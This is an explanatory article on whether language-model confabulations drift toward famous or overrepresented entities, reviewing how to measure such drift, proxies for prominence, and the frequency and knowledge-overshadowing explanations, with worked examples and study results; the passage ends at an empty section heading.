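# Why language model confabulations drift toward famous and overrepresented entities

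## What the claim says and how it can be measured

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. When people ask one who wrote a line, who directed a film or which paper first reported a finding, some of its answers are fluent but false. Researchers usually call this hallucination. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define the term broadly enough to include logical contradictions as well. Confabulation is the better word for one kind of hallucination, a false statement that a model produces fluently, as if from memory.

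The claim is that when a language model gives a wrong name, the name tends to belong to someone more prominent than the right answer. For example, a model would attribute a forgotten journalist's line to Mark Twain far more often than it would attribute a line of Twain's to the journalist. The same could hold for works, places and organisations, which together with people are called entities. Individual examples, which most regular users can probably supply, cannot show whether the claim is true, because famous names are common among right answers too.

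### How a model arrives at a name

A model does not pick a name from a list. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The director of the film was" it might put 4% on one first name, 3% on another and tiny amounts on thousands more. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole name is the product of these steps:

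P(name | question) = P(first token | question) × P(second token | question, first token) × …

During training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal weights to give more probability to the word that actually came next. This rewards matching the text and includes no separate check for truth. Each occurrence of a name shapes the weights, so a name that occurs a million times shapes them far more often than one that occurs twice.

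Training text mentions some entities far more often than others. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often randomly sampled entities appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens of public training data for the OLMo models. A few entities had huge counts and most had small ones, a pattern called a long tail. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, linked mentions in English Wikipedia to the entities they refer to, and only 0.3% of entities fell into the most-mentioned class.

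Before a model uses any memory specific to the question, some answers are already more probable than others. These starting probabilities are called the prior. An older kind of software that matches names in a text to database entries also relies on a prior. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of "Elvis", which on its own is much more likely to mean Presley than Costello. The prior changes with the cue. "Trump" points to Donald Trump, while "Donald" points to Donald Duck. A model's likeliest name is therefore the one most common in similar contexts, which may not be that of the most famous person overall.

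### Four outcomes that look alike

Sometimes the person named in the answer doesn't exist. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes models combining real-sounding surnames in the right field into author lists that match no actual paper. An invented author has no citations or page views, so there is no prominence to measure.

In other cases, the model attributes an invented work to a real person. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that Walters and Wilder manually checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the fabricated ones often paired a real author's name with a fictitious title.

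A model can also attach a real but wrong entity to something that exists. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, reports a published reference that gives a real paper's title and venue but lists no correct authors. This error can vary independently of fabrication, so *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats the two as distinct failures. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the correct authors less than half as often.

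Finally, the answer may be real and fitting, but also prominent. *GhostCite* (2026) repeatedly asked models for citations, and the ones that recurred most were well-known papers such as "U-Net" in computer vision. These citations are not errors. If a model keeps choosing them over equally suitable obscure papers, that is selection skew, which fact-checking can't detect because each citation is correct.

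A study can detect drift toward real people only in cases where a model credits a real person with an invented work or with someone else's real work. A study that only counts famous names in a model's output cannot separate drift from selection skew or from correct answers.

Accuracy figures can also be mistaken for evidence that errors drift toward famous names. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave quotations to 11 models and sorted the replies into right author, wrong author and no author. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame. This shows that less famous authors lose credit more often, but the credit might go to a celebrity, to an equally obscure writer or to no one.

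### The right baseline

Drift is the excess prominence of the entities in a model's errors over that of the correct answers to the same questions. If w is the entity that the model named and r the correct one, drift is the typical value of

prominence(w) − prominence(r)

across all the wrong answers. With counts this lopsided, medians or logarithms serve better than a plain average, which one superstar can swamp.

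The most important part of the definition is "to the same questions", because the correct answers may themselves be concentrated on famous entities. Suppose that 30% of the correct references on some topic belong to the most-cited 1% of papers. If 30% of the model's mistaken references also point to that top 1%, the model has reproduced the existing concentration and there is no drift, even though those papers are only 1% of the total. If the figure among the errors were 45%, the drift would be 15 percentage points.

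Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, made almost exactly this comparison. They asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players, and they measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia pages, in different languages, linked to the answer. These are the medians for GPT-3.5, by now an old model:

| Question | Correct answer, where the model was right | Correct answer, where the model was wrong | Name the model gave, where it was wrong |
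|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of a player | 132 | 75 | 186 |
| Performer of a song | 64 | 31.5 | 39 |
| Director of a film | 28 | 21 | 5 |

The drift is large for birthplaces and slight for songs. For films it reverses, with wrong directors considerably more obscure than the right ones. Whatever causes the drift therefore does not operate on every kind of question.

Comparing the wrong performers the model named (39) with the performers it got right (64) would misleadingly suggest that errors drift toward obscurity. Models fail more often when the right answer is obscure, so the correct answers in the table's second column are less prominent than those in the first.

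Ni and colleagues report that in most errors, the wrong answer was either more popular than the right one or appeared more often alongside the subject of the question. This summary finding deserves some suspicion because an either-or test is easy to pass by chance, just as two unrelated coin tosses give at least one head three times in four. The comparison on popularity alone is more informative. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, depending on the type of question, and without drift one would expect about half.

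Even true drift does not prove that a model favours fame, because when the right answer is very obscure, almost any wrong answer names someone better known. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) documents this problem in multiple-choice tests built from two standard question sets, EntityQuestions and MuSiQue. About half of the correct answers scored below 0.1 on a popularity scale from 0 to 1, and correct options were often less popular than the wrong ones. A program that chose at random could drift toward the famous on such a test. To show a preference, researchers also need to compare the model's wrong answers with a random draw from the plausible wrong answers.

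Fabricated references pose a different problem, because a paper that does not exist has no correct author. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared the scholars named in such references with those named in real references from the same month and field. This comparison accounts for the usual concentration of credit within a field, but it does not identify whom the citing sentence should have credited, so it is a looser measure than the one in the table.

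### What counts as prominent

Nobody can observe prominence directly, and each stand-in for it has its own blind spots.

The number of times an entity is mentioned in the training data is the closest measure of what shaped the model. Outsiders cannot count these mentions for most commercial models because the companies keep the data private. Even when the data are open, mentions are hard to count because one name can refer to several things and one thing can have several names. "Buffalo" may be a city, a football team or an animal, and a text may call the team "the Bills" or just "they". Gottesman and colleagues tested the usual remedy, a search for every known alias, and found that at the greatest depth they checked, only 27% of the hits were about the right entity. With their own method, which works out what each mention refers to, the figure stayed at 97% or above.

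A raw count of an entity's mentions may also measure the wrong thing. In the same study, the number of passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer predicted a model's accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone did. A city can appear often in the training data but rarely alongside a particular athlete.

Many studies use Wikipedia page views because they are free and available for millions of entities. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced a widely used set of questions called PopQA, used monthly views as a proxy for how often people are likely to discuss an entity on the web. However, views measure readers' curiosity, which can surge after a model's training data end. Mozafari and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.76 between page views and mentions (1 would mean an identical order, 0 no relation), but only 0.10 among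 the rarest entities. Both figures are affected by the sample, which kept only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. Leaving out the middle raises the overall correlation, while looking only within the rarest group lowers it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a weaker overall correlation of 0.35, but its sample of Wikipedia text was so small that ESPN, the sports broadcaster, appeared only once.

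Tests on the models themselves give more support for using page views as a measure of popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* computed the probability that each of 22 models gives to an entity's name with no question attached. The correlation between this probability and page views averaged 0.70 across the models and never fell below 0.51.

Citations are the natural measure of a scholar's prominence. They track standing within research, which is what matters when the question is who gets credit for scholarly work. But a middling biomedical researcher can have more citations than a leading historian, older scholars have had longer to collect them, and a popular author may be a household name with hardly any. Citation counts can also combine the work of several people who share a common surname. Search-engine hits, which Berman and colleagues used, have the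 same problem with shared names.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) proposes testing the models themselves. Its score, NameRank, is the share of 36 models that can produce at least one specific, correct and hard-to-guess fact about a person, so a score of 0.12 means that about four models could. This comes closest to measuring recognition directly, but it requires a hand-checked reference answer for every person and cannot serve as independent evidence of fame in the world.

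In practice, any of these proxies can distinguish Churchill from an unknown clerk, but none can reliably rank two unknown clerks. A finding of drift that depends on small differences among obscure entities is therefore weak evidence unless it also holds with a different proxy.

### People do it too

Nigel Rees, a British writer who has edited many books of quotations, coined the term "Churchillian drift" for the way obscure people's lines get credited to famous ones. Shapiro traces a few examples in *You can quote them*. In 1942 a magazine printed a joke about an unnamed official who objected to impertinence "up with which I will not put"; by 1948 the retort was attributed to Churchill. The line "lies, damned lies, and statistics" was credited to Disraeli, though the first known use of those exact words is in a speech by Arthur Balfour that a newspaper quoted in 1892. Of the four earliest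 variants to mention statistics, all from 1891, two were attributed to Charles Dilke, a politician few now remember. Richard Langworth, who edits collections of authentic Churchill quotations, estimated for Smithsonian's *The Illustrious History of Misquoting Winston Churchill* that at least 80 famous sayings attributed to Churchill may not be his. The same article puts Churchill's output at some 15 million words, so it is not foolish to guess that he is the source of a quotation.

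Stigler's law is a related claim about credit in science. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. For example, Georges Lemaître derived Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble. Stigler credited his own law to the sociologist Robert Merton, who had also described cumulative advantage, the process by which people with recognition gain more of it. The parallel is loose, since Stigler's law requires only that the name be wrong, and the person honoured may be no more famous than the one forgotten.

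These habits matter for measurement because models learn from human writing. In an example from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a model attributed "Only the dead have seen the end of war" to Plato, while the answer key credits George Santayana. Many people make the same mistake in print, so the model may have learned it the same way it learns facts. A fair test of drift has to distinguish these inherited errors from those the model introduces.

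### Three explanations

On the frequency view, a model with no usable memory of the answer falls back on its prior, which favours names that are common in the training data. On the overshadowing view, the model learned the lesser-known fact, but a better-known fact that shares part of its wording or context displaces it. On the post-training view, the default answer comes from the stage after next-word prediction training, when developers use example answers, preferences or rewards to shape the model's responses.

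The explanations differ on what the model has stored when it errs. If it falls back on a common name because it never learned the right one, rewording the question should not produce the right name. If a stronger fact overshadows the right one, removing the wording the two facts share should often bring out the right name. If post-training sets the default, the same model should drift differently before that stage. The explanations also predict different wrong answers. Fallback favours whoever is most common for that type of question, while overshadowing favours a better-known neighbour of the right answer, such as a film's producer in place of its director. Post-training could favour a stock name that frequency alone would not predict. How far such errors reinforce existing hierarchies depends partly on which of these people are wrongly credited. The remedies are disputed because they also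 depend on what the model has stored. Teaching a model to admit ignorance helps most if its confidence is low when it errs, and supplying a document helps only if the document can outweigh what is already in the model's weights.

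## The view that models fall back on what is common when memory fails

Suppose a model must continue "The author of this paper is" but has stored nothing useful about the paper. An admission of ignorance is an unlikely continuation because, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, people seldom start a sentence and then write that they have no idea how it ends. The best available prediction is therefore a name typical of the field, which will be a common one. The frequency view holds that drift occurs when the model outputs this prediction as its answer.

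The view is attractive because it doesn't assume any special flaw in the model. Plenty of evidence also shows that models fail to recall obscure facts more often than well-known ones, but much less shows what they say instead. Less obviously, a habit of guessing common names would not be enough to produce drift.

### General patterns come before particular facts

One experiment shows most clearly where such a fallback could come from. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. Each biography listed a birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. No fact followed from any other, so a model could reliably predict someone's birthplace only if it had learned that person's birthplace.

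Training went through three stages. Very early on, the models learned how often each answer occurs, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Their performance then stalled for a long time at the best level possible using only these overall frequencies, with no knowledge of individuals. After that, they started to connect particular people with particular facts. The stall lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, perhaps because a model has to see several examples about the same person before it can tell that the facts belong to that person.

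In real training text, most people appear only a few times. For many of them, a model plausibly never gets past the middle stage and has only the overall frequencies to guess from. But in the experiment, as soon as the models began to learn individual facts, they became overconfident about people they had never seen. A trained model's guesses about an unfamiliar person are therefore more lopsided than the training frequencies, though they don't necessarily lean toward the most common answer.

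### Memory fails more often for the obscure

There is good evidence that repetition in the training data improves a model's recall of facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from two standard quiz sets and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

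Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human annotators who had the background text in front of them did best on these questions. The researchers then deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a smaller model from scratch on the remaining documents. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, which is hard to explain unless the repetition had been causing the recall.

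Their counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question. "Ten documents" may therefore mean three or four that state the fact. Like Gottesman and colleagues, they found that counting an entity on its own can mislead. The number of documents that mention the answer also predicted accuracy across all questions, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times.

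Later models are also mostly less accurate about less popular entities. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B declined from the most popular entities to the least popular. Both models did badly on academic subjects at every level of popularity. Even for the best-known entities in that domain, GPT-4 answered 16% of questions correctly and Llama 2-70B 13%. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 600 entities and found that 37% of what DeepSeek V3.2 stated about the most obscure group was correct, compared with 48% for the best-known group. For Llama 4 Scout, the figure stayed between 43% and 46%, but that model produced less than a tenth of the reference facts for every group, which left little room for it to favour the best-known entities.

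In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to profile 100,000 physicists, then checked the research areas, affiliations and collaborators the models gave. Recognition rose strongly with citations. The models also agreed with one another more about physicists with over 10,000 citations than about the rest.

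Liu and colleagues also studied a natural experiment in which 53 of the physicists acquired Wikipedia pages between October 2023, when Claude 3's training data ended, and April 2024, when Claude 3.5's ended. Gaining a page raised a physicist's chance of being recognized by an estimated 27 percentage points compared with similar physicists (95% confidence interval 17 to 37). This is roughly the reverse of Kandpal's deletion experiment. The page itself may not explain the whole increase, because people often get a Wikipedia page when a prize or a discovery has just put their name in the news.

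Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three models to list the co-authors of 1,596 researchers, about half with many citations and half with few. Their score is roughly the share of a researcher's real co-authors whose surnames the model produced. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for highly cited researchers and 0.35 for the others. The matching accepted fairly different spellings, which favours researchers with many co-authors because a guess is more likely to match one of them by chance. With much stricter matching, the scores dropped to 0.33 and 0.10, so lenient matching does not explain the gap.

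The three models in this study differed greatly in size, and greater size seemed to help only with well-known researchers. For highly cited researchers, scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, and the largest model did best. For the other researchers, all three models scored between 0.32 and 0.35. If this holds more widely, building bigger models could widen the gap between how well they remember well-known and lesser-known people. Three models are too few to be sure of that, especially as the smallest beat the middle one.

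Invented references follow a similar pattern, though this finding rests on much less data. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental disorders. It fabricated 4 of 68 references (6%) on major depression, 17 of 60 (28%) on binge eating disorder, and 14 of 48 (29%) on body dysmorphic disorder, which is less widely known. With only two reviews per disorder, one unusual review can change these percentages a lot. For binge eating disorder, almost half of the references in the specialised review were fabricated, compared with a sixth in the general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher fabrication rate.

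None of these studies shows whom a model credits when its memory fails. Liu and colleagues scored each physicist as recognised or not, and Linardon and colleagues counted fabrications without analysing the names in them. Kalhor and Mashhadi discarded the co-author lists that the databases did not support, where drift would have been easiest to see.

### Why citations predict recognition so poorly

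If repetition drives recall, models should be better at recognising heavily cited researchers. They are, but the relationship is weak. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* gives NameRank scores for 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. Among 603 working researchers, citation counts explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition, and so did the h-index, which combines citations with the number of papers. Each measure leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained, which is a fair reason to question the frequency view.

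The best reply is that citations are a poor measure of how often a name appears in training text. A citation puts a name in a reference list, sometimes hidden behind "et al." Models also learn from news stories, lecture notes, blog posts, software manuals and encyclopedias, and two researchers with equal citations can differ enormously there. The NameRank results fit this reply in several ways:

- Computer scientists at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than colleagues at San Diego and Irvine with similar citation counts. Their work presumably gets more discussion on the English-language web.
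- The software library Tianshou scored 0.78 and its creator, Jiayi Weng, 0.22. People who write about a tool often leave out who made it.
- People listed as contributors in the system card for GPT-5, a long document describing a very famous model, averaged only 0.09. Most of them appear there only as one name in a long roster.
- A Chinese university course-review site with a large audience scored 0.14. Students used it and passed on what it does, but few people wrote about it by name.

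Liu and colleagues provide independent support, finding that among physicists with comparable citations, output and career stage, those with a Wikipedia page were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to be recognisable to a model.

The low figure also has a statistical explanation. The researchers in the NameRank sample had between 500 and 30,000 citations, which leaves out both the unknown and the most celebrated. Excluding both extremes usually weakens a correlation, just as height predicts success rather poorly among professional basketball players.

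A weakness of this reply is that nobody counted how often these 603 names occur in the training data. Without a count, "presence in the text" can explain any score after the fact. The closest thing to an outside check is a set of 258 news events with recorded daily Wikipedia page views. Peak daily views explained 34% of the variation in recognition, and the duration of interest added less than 5 percentage points. Page views thus explain more of the variation for events than citations do for researchers, but most of it remains unexplained. A convincing test would count names in the open training data of a model such as OLMo and compare the counts with what that model recalls. For now, the low figure for citations shows that they are a poor proxy for frequency, and it is only weak evidence against the idea that frequency matters.

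### How often a model must guess wrong

Kalai and Vempala gave the frequency view a mathematical basis by proving that, under certain conditions, a model must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which cannot be inferred from other facts.

The argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample of facts, the share that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next fact will be new. If a fifth of the facts in the training text appear only once, the model will never have seen about a fifth of the facts in fresh text.

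A well-calibrated model has to allow for this. In this setting, calibration means that the model generates statements about as often as statements of that kind occur in real text, so it must give roughly a fifth of its probability to statements it has not seen. But it has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are vastly more numerous: somebody had one lunch on Tuesday and did not have thousands of others. Nearly all of that fifth therefore goes to falsehoods. In outline,

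rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber facts. The result's simple form depends partly on assuming that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true and that none is far more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that without the assumption about probabilities, the guarantee weakens as the training set grows and eventually becomes empty. The experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) relied only on the general relationship between the three quantities, because the exact coefficients varied a good deal with model type, model size and data.

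In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model (one without post-training) should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because he was born in the autumn.

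The birthday example also shows why the theorem cannot establish whether confabulations drift toward famous entities. The proof assumes that the right answer to each question is drawn at random from equally likely possibilities. No answer is more popular than any other, so there is no popular answer for errors to drift toward. The minimum error rate also does not depend on whether the wrong answers name famous or obscure people.

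The theorem also fits references badly because few of them are facts seen only once. Kalai and Vempala observe that a published paper normally appears in many places, including its authors' CVs and several indexes, even if nobody cites it. The theorem therefore does not explain why a model should have to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may do so because they lack the capacity to store everything they read. Limited capacity would still favour papers that appear often, but this explanation is a conjecture and does not follow from the theorem.

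### The blind guess

Most people use models that have also gone through fine-tuning, a form of post-training. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) investigated what fine-tuning teaches a model to do with questions it cannot answer.

When a fine-tuning example asks for something that the model has already stored, the model can learn to bring out the stored fact. When it has stored nothing relevant, it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". Formally, it is the single set of probabilities P that gives the lowest total error over all the unfamiliar examples:

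blind guess = the P that minimises Σ error(P, expected answer)

P is the same for every question because the model has no question-specific information to use. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would move toward this guess as questions became less familiar.

They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in another, half were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even spread moved toward an even spread of answers, and the other moved toward B and C.

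"I don't know" worked in the same way. When the unfamiliar trivia questions in the fine-tuning data had that label, the model gave it more often as new questions became less familiar. Scattering the same number of "I don't know" labels at random had no such effect. Rewards also affected whether the model guessed or declined. It guessed when a right answer scored 2 points and either a wrong answer or a refusal scored −3, but declined when a refusal scored 0. This makes sense because a random guess among four options scores −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

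These experiments are the best direct demonstration of a fallback that follows frequencies instead of the question. They also complicate the simplest version of the frequency view, because the frequencies that mattered were those of the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, a tiny set next to the original training text. If the answers in those examples were mostly obscure people, the model might well learn to guess obscure names. Letters are also much simpler than names. In the trivia experiment, Kang and colleagues sorted answers only into right, wrong and "I don't know", so we can't tell whether the wrong ones were famous.

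### Why guessing common names is not enough

A small example shows that a model that guesses common names does not necessarily give famous people too much credit.

Suppose there are 100 papers on a topic. Author A wrote 50 of them, and 50 other people wrote one each. Someone asks a model who wrote each paper. The model remembers nothing about individual papers but has learned how often each author's name occurs, so it guesses A half the time and each of the others 1% of the time.

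On average, it wrongly credits A with 25 papers, because the others wrote 50 and it guesses A for half of those. It also takes 25 of A's own papers away, because it guesses somebody else for half of them. The two flows cancel. The same holds for any pair of authors. If p_i is the share of papers by author i, the chance that i is the true author and the model guesses j is

p_i × p_j

and the chance that j is the true author and the model guesses i is p_j × p_i, which is the same number. A receives credit in about a third of the errors but is also the wronged party in about a third, so the drift is zero. A reader who looked only at the wrong answers would see A's name again and again and could easily conclude that the model favours famous people.

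Two changes break the symmetry. The model might always give the likeliest name instead of guessing in proportion. Every answer is then A, and so is every error. Alternatively, the model might correctly recall all of A's papers and guess only about the rest. Errors then arise only where the true author is obscure, and about half of them credit A. These are the averages for 100 questions:

| How the model answers | Right | Wrongly credits A | Takes credit from A | Mixes up two other authors |
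|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in proportion | 25.5 | 25 | 25 | 24.5 |
| Always gives the likeliest name | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalls A's papers, guesses in proportion on the rest | 50.5 | 25 | 0 | 24.5 |

Always naming A gets roughly twice as many answers right as proportional guessing. Adjusting a model to score well when it does not know the answer therefore pushes it toward the most common name, even if nobody intends that.

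Neither change has to be complete. Many systems generate text at a low "temperature", a setting that makes likely options more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and post-training can have a similar effect. If a temperature of 0.7 acted on whole names in the example, A's share of the guesses would rise from 50% to 84%.

Partial memory is enough too. If the model recalls a share a of A's papers and a share b of everyone else's, and guesses in proportion when recall fails, A's net gain per 100 questions is

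25 × (a − b)

so any advantage in recall for the prominent author produces some drift. Purely as an illustration, take 55% and 25%, the accuracies at the two ends of Kandpal's range. A would receive credit in 39% of the errors while being the true author in only 23% of them.

For the errors to cancel, guesses must also occur in the same proportions as true answers. Suppose A wrote 50 of 100 papers but accounts for 80% of the mentions in the training text. A model that guesses in proportion to those mentions would wrongly credit A with 40 papers and fail to credit A for only 10. The same imbalance arises when researchers fill a test with questions that have obscure answers.

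### What tips the balance

Better recall of prominent entities has by far the most evidence of these possibilities. It appears in quiz questions, profiles of physicists and lists of co-authors, and both the deletion experiment and the new Wikipedia pages suggest that repetition causes it. The medians Ni and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 also fit this.

The evidence that models settle on the single likeliest name is more mixed. Ni and colleagues had each model take the most probable token at every step, which should encourage this behaviour. For the birthplaces of basketball players, the wrong answers were concentrated in a few places. Only 13% of them were distinct, although some repetition is natural because players do share birthplaces. For songs and films, about 80% of the wrong answers were distinct. The models had no default name that they gave whenever they lacked the answer, presumably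 because a title already hints at a language, a period or a genre.

Multiple-choice tests point to a weak general pull toward fame. When *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* used randomly chosen wrong options, models picked one of the two more popular options about half the time, as expected by chance. The paper also found a strong link between choosing a popular option and being wrong, but this came from a version in which every wrong option was more popular than the right one, so any mistake was necessarily a popular choice. Making the wrong options more popular hardly changed the accuracy of several open models, and one of them, Gemma 2 9B, improved from 29% to 34%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65% to 59%.

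In another version, the right answer was "none of the above", and the wrong options were one very popular name and two obscure ones. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the right answer 11% of the time. The two obscure names must have received the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. Models therefore strongly preferred choosing a name to choosing "none of the above", but only mildly preferred the popular name to an obscure one. The paper instead presents the result as an overwhelming preference for popular names.

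Frequency alone is therefore not enough to explain drift. Combined with better memory for prominent entities, it can produce a moderate drift without a strong bias toward fame, and the evidence supports this version of the view. It explains the drift in birthplaces well, since the same cities could plausibly answer thousands of questions. Film directors are a problem for it, because there the drift reversed even though GPT-3.5 remembered prominent directors better than obscure ones. The typical wrong director also appeared together with the film in two Wikipedia articles. A model that had stored nothing about a film and simply produced a common name would be unlikely to name someone connected with the film.

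## The view that well-known facts crowd out lesser-known ones

Overshadowing could explain why the wrong directors GPT-3.5 named were often connected to the film. The model may have stored the right name but given another that it associated more strongly with the same film.

There is now good evidence that models often fail to produce facts they have stored, but the evidence that more famous facts cause these failures is considerably weaker.

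### How one fact overshadows another

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. The model associated "North Korea" so strongly with Kim that the word "singer" hardly affected the answer.

"Happy New" leads to "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". Training text contains far more New Year greetings, so a model learns that "Happy" usually leads to "Year". If "Groundhog" then carries too little weight, the model responds as if the prompt were only "Happy" and writes "Year". The resulting phrase, "Happy Groundhog Year", wrongly combines parts of two phrases, even though every sentence the model learned from was true.

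Zhang and colleagues measure this with a relative error rate:

R = (how often the popular answer appears when it is wrong) ÷ (how often it appears when it is right)

If a model gives the popular answer to 90% of the questions where it is right and to 45% of those where it is wrong, R is 0.5. They found that R depends on three quantities:

- **Relative popularity (P)** is the number of training statements with the popular answer divided by the number with the rare one.
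- **Relative length (L)** is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the words that distinguish the rare fact. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words and only "singer" distinguishes it, so L is 7.
- **Model size (S)** is the number of adjustable weights.

With any two of these held fixed, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the third:

R = α log(P / P₀), R = β log(L / L₀), R = γ log(S / S₀)

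The Greek letters and the values marked with a zero are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, equal proportional increases add the same amount of error. Going from 5 popular statements per rare one to 10 adds as much error as going from 50 to 100. The law can hold only over a limited range, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

To get exact counts, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences of randomly chosen tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100 and model size from 160 million to 13 billion weights. They used the fitted curves to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about invented facts, such as when or where an event took place. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate.

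The effect of size is surprising because larger models usually make fewer factual errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and, in doing so, merge rare patterns into common ones. But the largest models in the experiment came from different families than the smallest, and the training sets were tiny, so the results are a weak basis for predictions about today's largest models.

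A bigger problem is that the law fits the frequency view just as well. In one of the fine-tuning tasks, five events had the answer "Dubai" and one had "Istanbul". A model that answers "Dubai" for the Istanbul event may have stored "Istanbul" and failed to produce it, or it may have learned nothing about that event and guessed the most common answer. Either way, errors increase as "Dubai" becomes more common.

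When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the open model OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Zhang and colleagues counted 431 mentions of outstanding male AI scientists in its training data and none of female ones. If that count is right, the data contained hardly any lesser-known facts for the well-known ones to crowd out, so it's doubtful that this example supports the view.

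### Kaplan's name on Tay's paper

In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures: How Does Inductive Bias Influence Scaling?" The right answer is Yi Tay, but the model named Kaplan, the lead author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

Tay and Kaplan both wrote papers with "Scaling Laws" in the title. On the overshadowing account, the model answered Kaplan because of those two words, despite the rest of the title. But about nine of the question's nineteen words distinguish Tay's paper, so L is roughly 2, much lower than in the North Korean example. If the law applies here, Kaplan's popularity must account for most of the error, and nobody outside DeepSeek can count how often each paper appears in its training data.

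This one answer also cannot show whether DeepSeek-V3 had stored Tay's authorship. If it had not, the frequency view explains the error without overshadowing, because Kaplan is the name that most often appears near "scaling laws".

Zhang and colleagues' proposed fix offers a way to investigate. Their method, CoDA, changes how software picks words from the model's probabilities and needs no new training. It hides parts of the question one at a time and compares the predictions with and without them. If hiding a word makes little difference, that word may be overshadowed. CoDA then favours answers that the word makes more likely:

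score = log P(answer | full question) − log P(answer | question with the word hidden)

Suppose the model gives Kaplan 60% with the full title and 70% with the distinguishing words hidden, while Tay gets 10% and 1%. Kaplan scores log(0.6 / 0.7), about −0.15, and Tay scores log(0.1 / 0.01), about 2.3. The method picks Tay, although the model gives Kaplan six times the probability with the full title. The subtraction penalises a common answer whether or not it is wrong, so the method depends on correctly detecting which words the model underweights.

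On a synthetic test of overshadowing, CoDA raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 21.6% to 49.5%. Since CoDA only changes how the same model's probabilities are used, the weights must have held some trace of many of the answers the model had failed to give. The method worked less well as relative popularity and relative length increased.

CoDA also raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on two public tests. Accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.9% on a test where the model must finish a proverb with an unusual word, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on one where it is given a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. Both tests include the right answer in the prompt, so the gains show that the model followed the prompt more closely. They provide little evidence about whether CoDA helps it recall lesser-known facts from training.

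### Facts that are stored but do not come out

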